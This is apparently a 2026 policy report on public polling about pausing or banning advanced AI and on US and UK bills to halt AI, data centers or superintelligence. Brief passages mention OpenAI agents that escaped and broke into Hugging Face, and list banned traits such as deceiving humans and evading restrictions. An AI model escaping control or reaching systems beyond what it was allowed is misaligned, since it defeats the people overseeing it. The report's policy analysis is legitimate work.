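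Respondents first read a fairly long description that defined superhuman AI as significantly exceeding the best human performance "across virtually all cognitive tasks" and mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. They also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Most people have never heard this, so the poll measured what Americans think after a briefing that the institute had paid for. The results may be a fair guide to opinion after an unopposed campaign.

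In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Respondents had to accept or reject the whole package, so the 68% does not measure support for either part alone.

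In April 2023, Elsey and Moss found no difference by political identity in support for a pause. The Data for Progress poll found support from 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. That nine-point gap is small for American politics and could reflect the bill's progressive sponsors. But voters often follow their party's leaders on unfamiliar subjects, so the gap could grow if those leaders take opposite sides.

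The table gives the main American results for each attitude. Where two percentages appear together, the first is the share who support the stated position and the second is the share who oppose it.

| Attitude | Date | Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Key wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 2021 to 2026, yearly | Pew Research Center, for itself | US adults | "More concerned than excited" | 37, 38, 52, 51, 50, 52% |
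| Concern | 2023, 2025, 2026 | Gallup, with Bentley University | US adults | AI does "more harm than good" | 40, 31, 39% |
| Too fast | Summer 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, listed by AI Impacts | US voters | "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" | 72 to 12% |
| Too fast | February 2026 | Pew Research Center, for itself | US adults | AI is advancing "too quickly" | 63% |
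| Too fast | September 2026 | Labow, for AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 64% |
| Pause | 3 April 2023 | YouGov, for itself | 20,810 adults | "A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after a summary of the letter | 69 to 13% |
| Pause | 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov, for itself | 1,000 citizens, in three groups | The same pause with no arguments, the letter's arguments, or both sides' | 57, 61, 60% |
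| Pause | 14 April 2023 | Elsey and Moss, for Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | A pause on certain kinds of AI research, with both sides' views | 51 to 25% |
| Pause | 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, listed by AI Impacts | US public | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49 to 25% |
| Pause | July–August 2025 | Verasight, for itself | 1,509 adults | "Temporary pause", "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67 to 16% |
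| Pause | September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | "Immediate pause" until safety is proven | 64% |
| Ban | September–October 2025 | Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI should "never be developed" | 30% |
| Ban, temporary | June 2026 | AI Policy Institute, for itself | 1,007 likely voters | Bar AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation | 63 to 17% |
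| Ban, temporary | June 2026 | AI Policy Institute, for itself | 1,007 likely voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21 to 66% |
| Pause and ban together | September 2026 | Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders-Casar bill | 68 to 25% |

### How a poll can manufacture a majority

Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, especially when they know little about the subject. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It probably affected the Bryson Gillette poll, which tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do and grouped the lowest-scoring 15% separately. An immediate pause was the second most popular approach in that group, yet 39% of the group also supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. The group may have been divided, but more likely a fair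 number of people said yes to both.

The same poll is also evidence that public caution does not simply reflect ignorance. Among people with high knowledge scores, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. In YouGov's 2023 experiment, people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as everyone else to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one, because so few of them were unsure. Experience with AI seems to make people more likely to have an opinion, but not all the same one. People who called themselves advanced or expert were unusually likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%.

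A sponsor can honestly influence a poll's result by choosing which questions to ask, how to describe the options and what to put in the press release. The AI Policy Institute says in *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* that its role is to "gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition. But sponsorship does not explain the recent majorities for a pause. Verasight, which paid for its own survey and has no obvious stake in the answer, found 67% support, slightly more than the Future of Life Institute did.

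Many of these polls use opt-in panels, whose members signed up to take surveys. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, but weighting can't fully correct for traits they don't measure. People who take surveys online may well feel differently about technology from people who don't. The usual margin of error assumes a random sample, so it understates the uncertainty of an opt-in poll. AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, which makes its 64% one of the most reliable figures available. That figure is close to the opt-in results on pace, so the majority probably isn't a result of opt-in sampling.

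The effect of a "not sure" option varies. Pew offered one when it asked about the pace of AI, and 16% chose it, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of its three main answers. The share saying "too fast" was practically the same in both polls, but more people in AP-NORC's said the pace was about right or too slow. The undecided may therefore lean toward the status quo when they have to choose. On a pause, they may lean toward supporting one. One YouGov result in the AI Impacts list has 80% for a six-month pause and 19% against, with hardly anyone unsure. In two other YouGov results on the list, about a fifth of people or more were unsure and support was below 60%.

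Elsey and Moss warned that questions like these can produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot about something they have never considered. They estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's effects. According to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% of Americans in 2023 thought AI was the most important political issue. AI had become more prominent by June 2026, when 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected it to become a more important political issue. That is a forecast about politics, which respondents could make without caring about AI themselves.

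### What happens when a halt has competition

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is the most useful test of firmness because the 1,007 likely voters surveyed had to choose between policies. In one question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. But when voters had to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, only 21% chose the ban, while 66% chose the standards and 13% were not sure.

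Both the statement and the ban would hold back powerful AI until someone shows that it is safe. If everyone in the sample answered both questions, at least 61% of voters agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban, and at least 48% agreed with the statement and chose the standards (82 + 66 − 100 = 48). A campaigner could therefore truthfully cite the same poll to show that four in five voters want to hold back superhuman AI as an industry lobbyist could to show that four in five did not choose a ban.

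Agreement bias explains some of this gap, but a voter could also give both answers without contradiction. The statement was about AI smarter than humans, while the ban would have stopped anything stronger than the models of June 2026. The standards also included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, so a voter who wanted control could get it without a ban. A supporter of a halt would object that this assumes the guardrails would work, when the case for a halt is that nobody yet knows how to build them. If the question had said that the standards might fail, the ban would presumably have won more support.

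The same ban won by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation, so much of the support for a halt seems to be support for regulating AI in some way. This suggests that opponents of a halt in Congress could draw away most of the ban's supporters by offering mandatory standards. They would have to accept real regulation, though, since offering voters nothing would make the ban more appealing.

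Support for a local ban on data centers fell by a third under the same treatment, compared with two thirds for the ban on more powerful AI. It was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was data centers whose AI had to meet safety rules. Support probably fell less because AI safety rules do nothing about noise, land or electricity bills. People who oppose a data center for those reasons gain nothing from the compromise, so they are more dependable supporters of a data center moratorium than most people who tell a pollster they want to pause AI.

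Polls that ask people to choose between caution and speed also find large majorities for caution, and those majorities have changed very little. In 2023, 82% of respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll preferred going "slowly and deliberately" to speeding up, according to AI Impacts. In December 2025, eight in ten voters in the Fox News poll preferred a careful approach to a rapid one aimed at staying ahead of China. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of respondents to a Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

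In that Gallup survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of adults must therefore want both safety rules that slow AI down and an American lead in AI. A country might manage both with modest rules. A halt that applied only to American companies would force these people to choose, and neither Fox News nor Gallup asked them to. Opponents of a halt rely heavily on the argument about China, so the most valuable questions pollsters have yet to ask Americans are whether their country should stop while China continues, and whether it should stop if China stops too.

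Competition with China seems to matter less to the public than to politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But people rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them, whereas an opponent's advertisement would present the two as a choice.

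CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This fits the AI Policy Institute's results. AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion from 28 polls in 2023, finding that most people preferred slowing AI to accelerating it and supported a pause on some development, but not a ban on AI. Public opinion fits pacing better than it fits any kind of halt, as it already did in 2023.

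Voters also disagree about who should impose a halt. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the Bryson Gillette poll, the most popular choice for deciding whether to develop advanced AI was international scientific organisations, which have no power to stop anyone. In the same poll, 67% thought that superhuman AI would be developed and only 23% thought that something would prevent it. Voters who don't expect a halt are unlikely to punish a politician for failing to deliver one.

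### How far the American results carry over

Britons seem to feel about as uneasy about AI as Americans do. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in April 2026 and found that 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies, 41% were afraid of AI, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each question, so many Britons had no settled view. The survey covered feelings about AI and use of it, so it doesn't measure support for a pause. Disliking AI does not necessarily mean wanting to stop it, and more respondents expected to use AI in future than did not, by 43% to 26%.

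There is good evidence of a general wish for caution in the European Union. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary survey results*, found a broad consensus among Americans and Europeans that AI needs careful management. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that, including the companies, so we can infer little from it about support for a halt.

Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) found Americans more pessimistic than people in most of the 32 countries it surveyed about how AI will affect the job market and online disinformation. If pessimism about AI goes with support for stopping it, as Elsey and Moss found within the United States, then support for a halt is probably lower in much of the world than in American polls.

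An international halt would also require people to trust foreign governments to enforce it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, the less trusted two of the three. That distrust might make people in other countries want a halt more, but it would also make them doubt that either country would keep to one.

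No comparable poll of the Chinese public on a pause or a ban appears to exist. A good one would be hard to run, because people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. It would also matter less than an American poll does, since China's leaders do not face competitive national elections. Whether China agreed to a halt would depend mainly on what those leaders believe about AI's dangers and American intentions, and American polls do not reveal those beliefs.

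## Bills that would halt AI development or data center construction

In 2026, legislators introduced three bills based on some of the campaigners' demands. One would stop the construction of AI data centers in the United States, another would ban superintelligence there, and the third would ban it in Britain. None appears to have had a hearing or a committee vote by early December.

| Bill | Introduced | What would stop | What would end the halt | Heaviest penalty |
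|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US) | March 2026, by Bernie Sanders | Building or upgrading AI data centers | New laws on AI safety, workers and data centers | None stated |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | September 2026, by Alex Sobel | Superintelligence, and work that brings it closer | Nothing short of repeal | Life in prison |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | September 2026, by Sanders and Greg Casar | Superintelligence and its "precursors", permanently; other advanced AI, for a time | For the pause only, a new federal department with rules in place | 20 years in prison |

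### The data center moratorium

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, and it went to the Commerce Committee. He is the only sponsor named in its text. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced the bill with him and planned a companion bill in the House (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

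A site would count as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It would also count if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid-cooled hardware or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. That second test doesn't mention AI, so it could also cover a large weather-forecasting supercomputer.

The bill would let existing data centers keep running but would ban upgrading them. It counts equipment and server racks as part of a data center, so "upgrading" might include replacing old chips with new ones. If it did, the moratorium would restrict frontier AI much more than a ban on new buildings would, because companies could not add computing power at their existing sites.

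The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, preventing job losses from AI and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that they have local consent and use union labor. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting these conditions, so they are better understood as the sponsors' list of demands.

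Enforcement would be fairly light. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill contains no fines or prison terms of its own.

To address foreign competition, the bill would also require the commerce secretary to block exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Noor notes that this would include China. It would probably also include almost every other country, since the comparable laws, which the United States itself lacks, would have to cover union jobs and the sharing of AI's wealth.

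### Towns that have already stopped construction

Since August 2025, towns and counties in states including Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina have passed temporary bans on building data centers. By March 2026 at least 11 states were considering similar policies, according to a count by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that Noor cites. A local ban in force is at stage 7 of the acceptance scale for that town or county, while the federal proposal, which Congress has not passed, is at stage 3.

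Most motives behind the data center campaign have little to do with losing control of AI. In December 2025, more than 200 groups led by the environmental organisation Food and Water Watch asked Congress for a national moratorium, citing electricity bills and the climate. Noor also describes disputes over water in drought-prone areas and cites a Bloomberg analysis in which power costs rose 267% over five years in some regions with many data centers. Residents also complain about noise, and Sanders's bill would require the energy secretary to report it for each site.

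In a February 2026 poll, respondents were shown pairs of concerns about data centers and chose one from each. They chose utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included it, and energy consumption in 59%. Because every option was about data centers, the poll doesn't measure how either concern compares with a fear of uncontrollable AI.

Companies can answer many of these complaints without slowing AI by paying for their own power, using less water or building farther from houses. In March the Trump administration had technology executives pledge to protect households from higher electricity rates, although critics called the pledges unenforceable. A local ban may also just move construction to the next county, which would satisfy residents who object to the noise but not people who fear superintelligence.

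Sanders's bill tries to unite these groups. Its findings quote the 2023 pause letter at length and cite the 2025 superintelligence statement, while most of its conditions concern jobs, electricity bills and local consent. In Kingdon's terms, Sanders has attached one solution to several problems. This probably creates a larger coalition than fear of AI could alone, but some of the problems have easier solutions, and many supporters could drop out once they had cheaper electricity or a veto over local building.

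The moratorium has also drawn opposition from within the Democratic Party. In February, before Sanders introduced the bill, Representative Sam Liccardo argued in an op-ed that slowing innovation would let China write the rules for the next century (reprinted by his office as *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, 2026). The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) objected that almost every American with a retirement account owns part of the companies that build and supply AI, but it agreed with Sanders about ending subsidies.

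### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September, Sanders announced a second bill with Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left wing of House Democrats. The sponsors published only a summary that day and released the full text on 23 September. The bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

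The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

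The length of the pause would depend largely on the president. The pause ends when rules exist, whether or not anyone has learned to control AI, so a president who opposed it could hire quickly and issue weak rules. A president who supported it could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and few federal departments are ever fully staffed. The threshold, a fixed number of operations, is also a rough measure of danger, because stronger models will fall below it as companies learn to get more from the same amount of computation.

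People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. The 3 September summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

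The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop other countries from building it. But the American ban and pause would take effect even without an agreement.

### ControlAI and the British bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence prohibited, wrote the British bill in full and invited members of parliament to introduce it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, did so on 8 September 2026. ControlAI has been briefing British lawmakers since November 2024 and, by its own count, has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

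More than 100 lawmakers support ControlAI's campaign, including Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative AI minister. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel put the number at over 125 but said they support binding regulations on the most powerful AI. Lawmakers could support such regulations without supporting the ban, so the total does not measure support for Sobel's bill.

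ControlAI's published draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets heavier penalties than the American bills. Anyone who developed superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The home secretary could also order a company to stop specified work for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law.

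The ban would have no end date and would apply only to work done in the United Kingdom. That would include projects with a substantial part of their technical or organisational steps there, so Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could not avoid the law just by training its models on foreign servers. The ban would not affect companies with no British operations. To reach them, the bill would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The bill can't bind other countries, and Sobel accepts that it may not produce an international agreement by itself.

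Parliament is unlikely to pass Sobel's private member's bill. Such bills, which legislators introduce without government sponsorship, very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government is led by Sobel's own party but said a ban was not the "right approach". It was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

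ControlAI's draft would also need some corrections. For example, one clause sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Section 13(7) only requires the home secretary to review a document.

### Would the bans cover today's models?

Whether the American bill would cover existing models depends on which version of its definition one reads. The 3 September summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale would probably qualify, because they write software, translate, answer medical questions and solve mathematical problems at least as well as a typical adult. But the summary doesn't specify which humans it means, and the answer is less clear if the comparison is with the best expert in each field.

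OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Astra does qualify, it already met the summary's definition of superintelligence that day.

By Stan's account, the text of 23 September raised the threshold from matching people across a broad range to beating human performance in "most" domains or tasks. A court would still have to decide which humans to compare with and how to count domains. AI might come out ahead in most of them if the test used exam questions but not if it used year-long projects. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) called the proposal naive about how hard such benchmarking is.

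A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so regulators would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

The bill bans some of those lesser abilities directly, so the definition of superintelligence matters much less. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to a clause on "precursor" characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers by getting around restrictions, deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and help design weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as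 well as intentional ones.

Reason argues that this clause would outlaw models already in use, and the sponsors' statements support that argument. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. A judge might read the clause more narrowly, but a company's lawyers could hardly advise it to rely on that when the penalty is prison. Because the clause covers possession, it might also apply to someone who had downloaded a capable model to a personal computer.

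This is much broader than what Sanders described in public. Axios quotes him calling superintelligence "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. A voter could want to ban that and still want to keep using the chatbots available in 2026.

The British draft defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The definition makes no comparison with human ability, so a system's legality would depend on whether it could do this, however intelligent it was. Released models probably do not meet this definition, although a prosecutor might argue that a model able to break into police systems unaided already does.

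The draft has its own list of precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each with little or no human direction. Developers would commit an offence by deliberately making a model materially better at one of these skills, but existing models would not become illegal for having them. If a model improved by accident, the law would presume that its developers had run a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, which is one part of proving recklessness.

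The American bill, read literally, would therefore ban many current models, while the British one would mostly allow them but make their successors very risky to build. That gives the British version a political advantage, because people would not lose products they already use. The tobacco laws in New Zealand and Britain suggest that restricting future users is easier than restricting current ones. For an AI company, the difference between the bills might be small, because a better general-purpose model will usually be better at hacking too.

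### Critics and the sponsors' replies

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called the American ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar addressed this kind of objection when he unveiled the bill, telling reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about AI's potential in medicine. Researchers could keep using systems that were below the threshold and had none of the listed traits. How much the ban would set back medicine depends on whether the next medical advances need the most powerful general models or can come from smaller, specialised ones.

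The sponsors have a weaker reply to the argument about China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he said that companies in no other industry make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance. That is a good answer to anyone who wants AI companies to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address what happens if China keeps developing AI. Sanders urged President Trump to work with President Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. That same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

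The sponsors' main argument is that companies are already losing control of their products. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. It also quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if it became too dangerous, and says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep them. The sponsors argue that the bill would make the companies keep these promises, though it would also take away the companies' power to judge the danger for themselves, which the promises had left to them.

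Some people who worry about AI think the ban goes too far. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Marcus supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. He opposes a permanent ban by one country because he expects it would leave the United States behind.

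Marcus prefers Aguirre's wording, which would let companies build stronger systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. He argues that this would give companies a reason to do the safety research, whereas only an act of Congress could lift the ban. Supporters of the ban might see that requirement as an advantage, since companies would find it easier to persuade one agency than both chambers of Congress and the president.

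Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The ban goes well beyond the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, but far fewer employees appear to have endorsed the bill than signed the letter.

### What three introduced bills amount to

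All three bills are at stage 3 of the acceptance scale. Sanders is an independent, but he sits with the Democrats and his co-sponsor is a Democrat, so the two do not amount to the cross-party support that stage 4 requires. The AI briefing he held for senators in September was not a committee hearing either. In Britain, politicians from several parties support ControlAI's campaign, but that is not the same as sponsoring the bill.

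The bills show that the idea of a halt has moved quickly. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek a ban on superintelligence, which suggests that Congress had no serious bill of this kind from 2023 to 2025. He was also the first member of Congress to back a national data center moratorium, after the groups' letter of December 2025. The general pause demanded in March 2023 took three and a half years to appear in a bill from a well-known senator, while the ban on superintelligence demanded in the 2025 statement took eleven months.

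The closest earlier bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to take part in a federal testing program before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who did not comply, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Developers that complied could still deploy their models, so the bill was not a halt. It also defined deployment as giving access to people outside the company (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025), so it would not have stopped anyone from building a dangerous model or using it internally.

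According to Congress Docket, Hawley's 2025 bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar pause, and already defined artificial superintelligence. LegiSletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists one Democratic and one Republican co-sponsor. This milder bill therefore reached stage 4, which neither of Sanders's proposed halts has done.

An introduced bill can matter even if it never gets a vote, because other people have to take a position on it. In response to Sobel's bill, the British government publicly rejected a ban and said it was considering something narrower. The Sanders-Casar bill made safety groups decide whether to support a ban or only warn about the danger. These responses are better evidence of feasibility than the introduction of a bill.

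Both American bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Casar already seems to be planning a narrower bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thought it might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would presumably leave out the new department and the general pause.

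A narrower bill would depend even more on how it defined "recursive self-improvement". Reason points out that the current text uses the term only once and never defines it. Programmers at AI companies already use AI to write code for the next model, so a broad definition would ban ordinary work, while a narrow one might let a company avoid the law by having an employee approve everything the AI does. As a compromise, ControlAI's draft would ban AI from doing a substantial part of AI research unless a person had approved the goals or methods before each important stage. That could still allow very fast progress if people approved each stage without checking it properly.

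## Conditional limits: powers to block or slow AI, and what AI companies accept

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed powers that would let officials stop a dangerous AI model, or slow AI development as a whole, without a general halt. Officials could still use some of these powers to impose a general halt. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and opposes a pause, has accepted most of the proposed powers.

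### How a limit can turn into a halt

The powers differ mostly in what happens when officials do nothing. If companies need approval before release, they can't release a finished model until officials approve it, whereas if officials only have a power to block, a company can go ahead unless they find the model too dangerous. An emergency shutdown power applies to models already in use, and the shutdown usually lasts as long as the danger does. A limit on how fast capabilities grow applies all the time, even without an incident, and its effect depends on the rate a regulator chooses, with a rate of zero amounting to a pause.

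American officials had already improvised some of these powers by the summer of 2026. The June export controls formally barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, explains that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone, and calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The government seemed caught by surprise. It used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

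OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience with GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the delayed rollout as "bad news". The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks this formalised government approval for releases.

Congress is therefore partly deciding whether to write rules for something the executive already does. That makes approval before release more feasible than if the idea were new. Without a law, though, an administration can drop the practice whenever it likes.

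### The FRONTIER Act, before and after its revision

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a longer discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in early June. The draft would have required frontier companies to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits, though Bullock pointed out that it would not have required them to fix what the auditors found. In exchange, the draft would have stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years.

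On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with four other sponsors. It narrowed the limits on state law and added a power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, so consecutive orders could suspend or restrict a model for 135 days before the secretary needed a new finding. Companies that disobeyed would risk penalties of up to $10 million for each day of a violation.

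*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk in which a model is likely to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition might have been hard to apply to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so officials would have had to show that something much worse was about to happen.

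This power would be a clumsy way to impose a general halt. An administration that wanted one would have to make a separate finding about every leading model and defend each at a hearing where the government carried the burden of proof. It might manage that after a disaster that cast doubt on all the models, but it would be unlikely to before then.

The July text also made this the only power that federal officials, including the president, could use to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. It would have given the government a clear way to stop a model but ruled out some improvised ones.

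*What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, shows that people praised the bill for different reasons. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but thought passing such a bill was still "a pretty heavy lift". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked it because it relied on audits and disclosure "rather than micromanaging model development". He probably would not have supported a bill that limited capability growth.

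By early December Trahan had a revised version, which leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not joined it, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state AI laws, so the revision may have removed much of the bill's appeal to Republicans.

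### Licences, growth limits and a kill switch

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system under which companies would need approval to release an advanced model, and independent organisations would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

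Approval at release would not cover unreleased models, like the OpenAI prototype that reached Hugging Face. A company could also use an unreleased model to build the next one, a kind of progress that worries many people asking for a slowdown.

The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use as well. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or public deployment. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people.

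The draft's most unusual clause would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, new authority over the pace of AI development. CAISI could require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development, presumably including computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

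In theory, CAISI could use this clause to impose a pause that Congress never voted on, by insisting on a bound so tight that companies could not build anything stronger. The word "specify" suggests that companies would write the bounds themselves, so the clause's effect would depend largely on which bounds CAISI was willing to accept. If CAISI accepted only zero growth, it would also invite a lawsuit. Bullock, writing about the Great American AI Act, warned that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into vague laws.

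Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model but probably could not control the industry's pace. In September, Amodei worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If that forecast is roughly right, the emergency orders matter more than the growth limits, which might not be in force in time.

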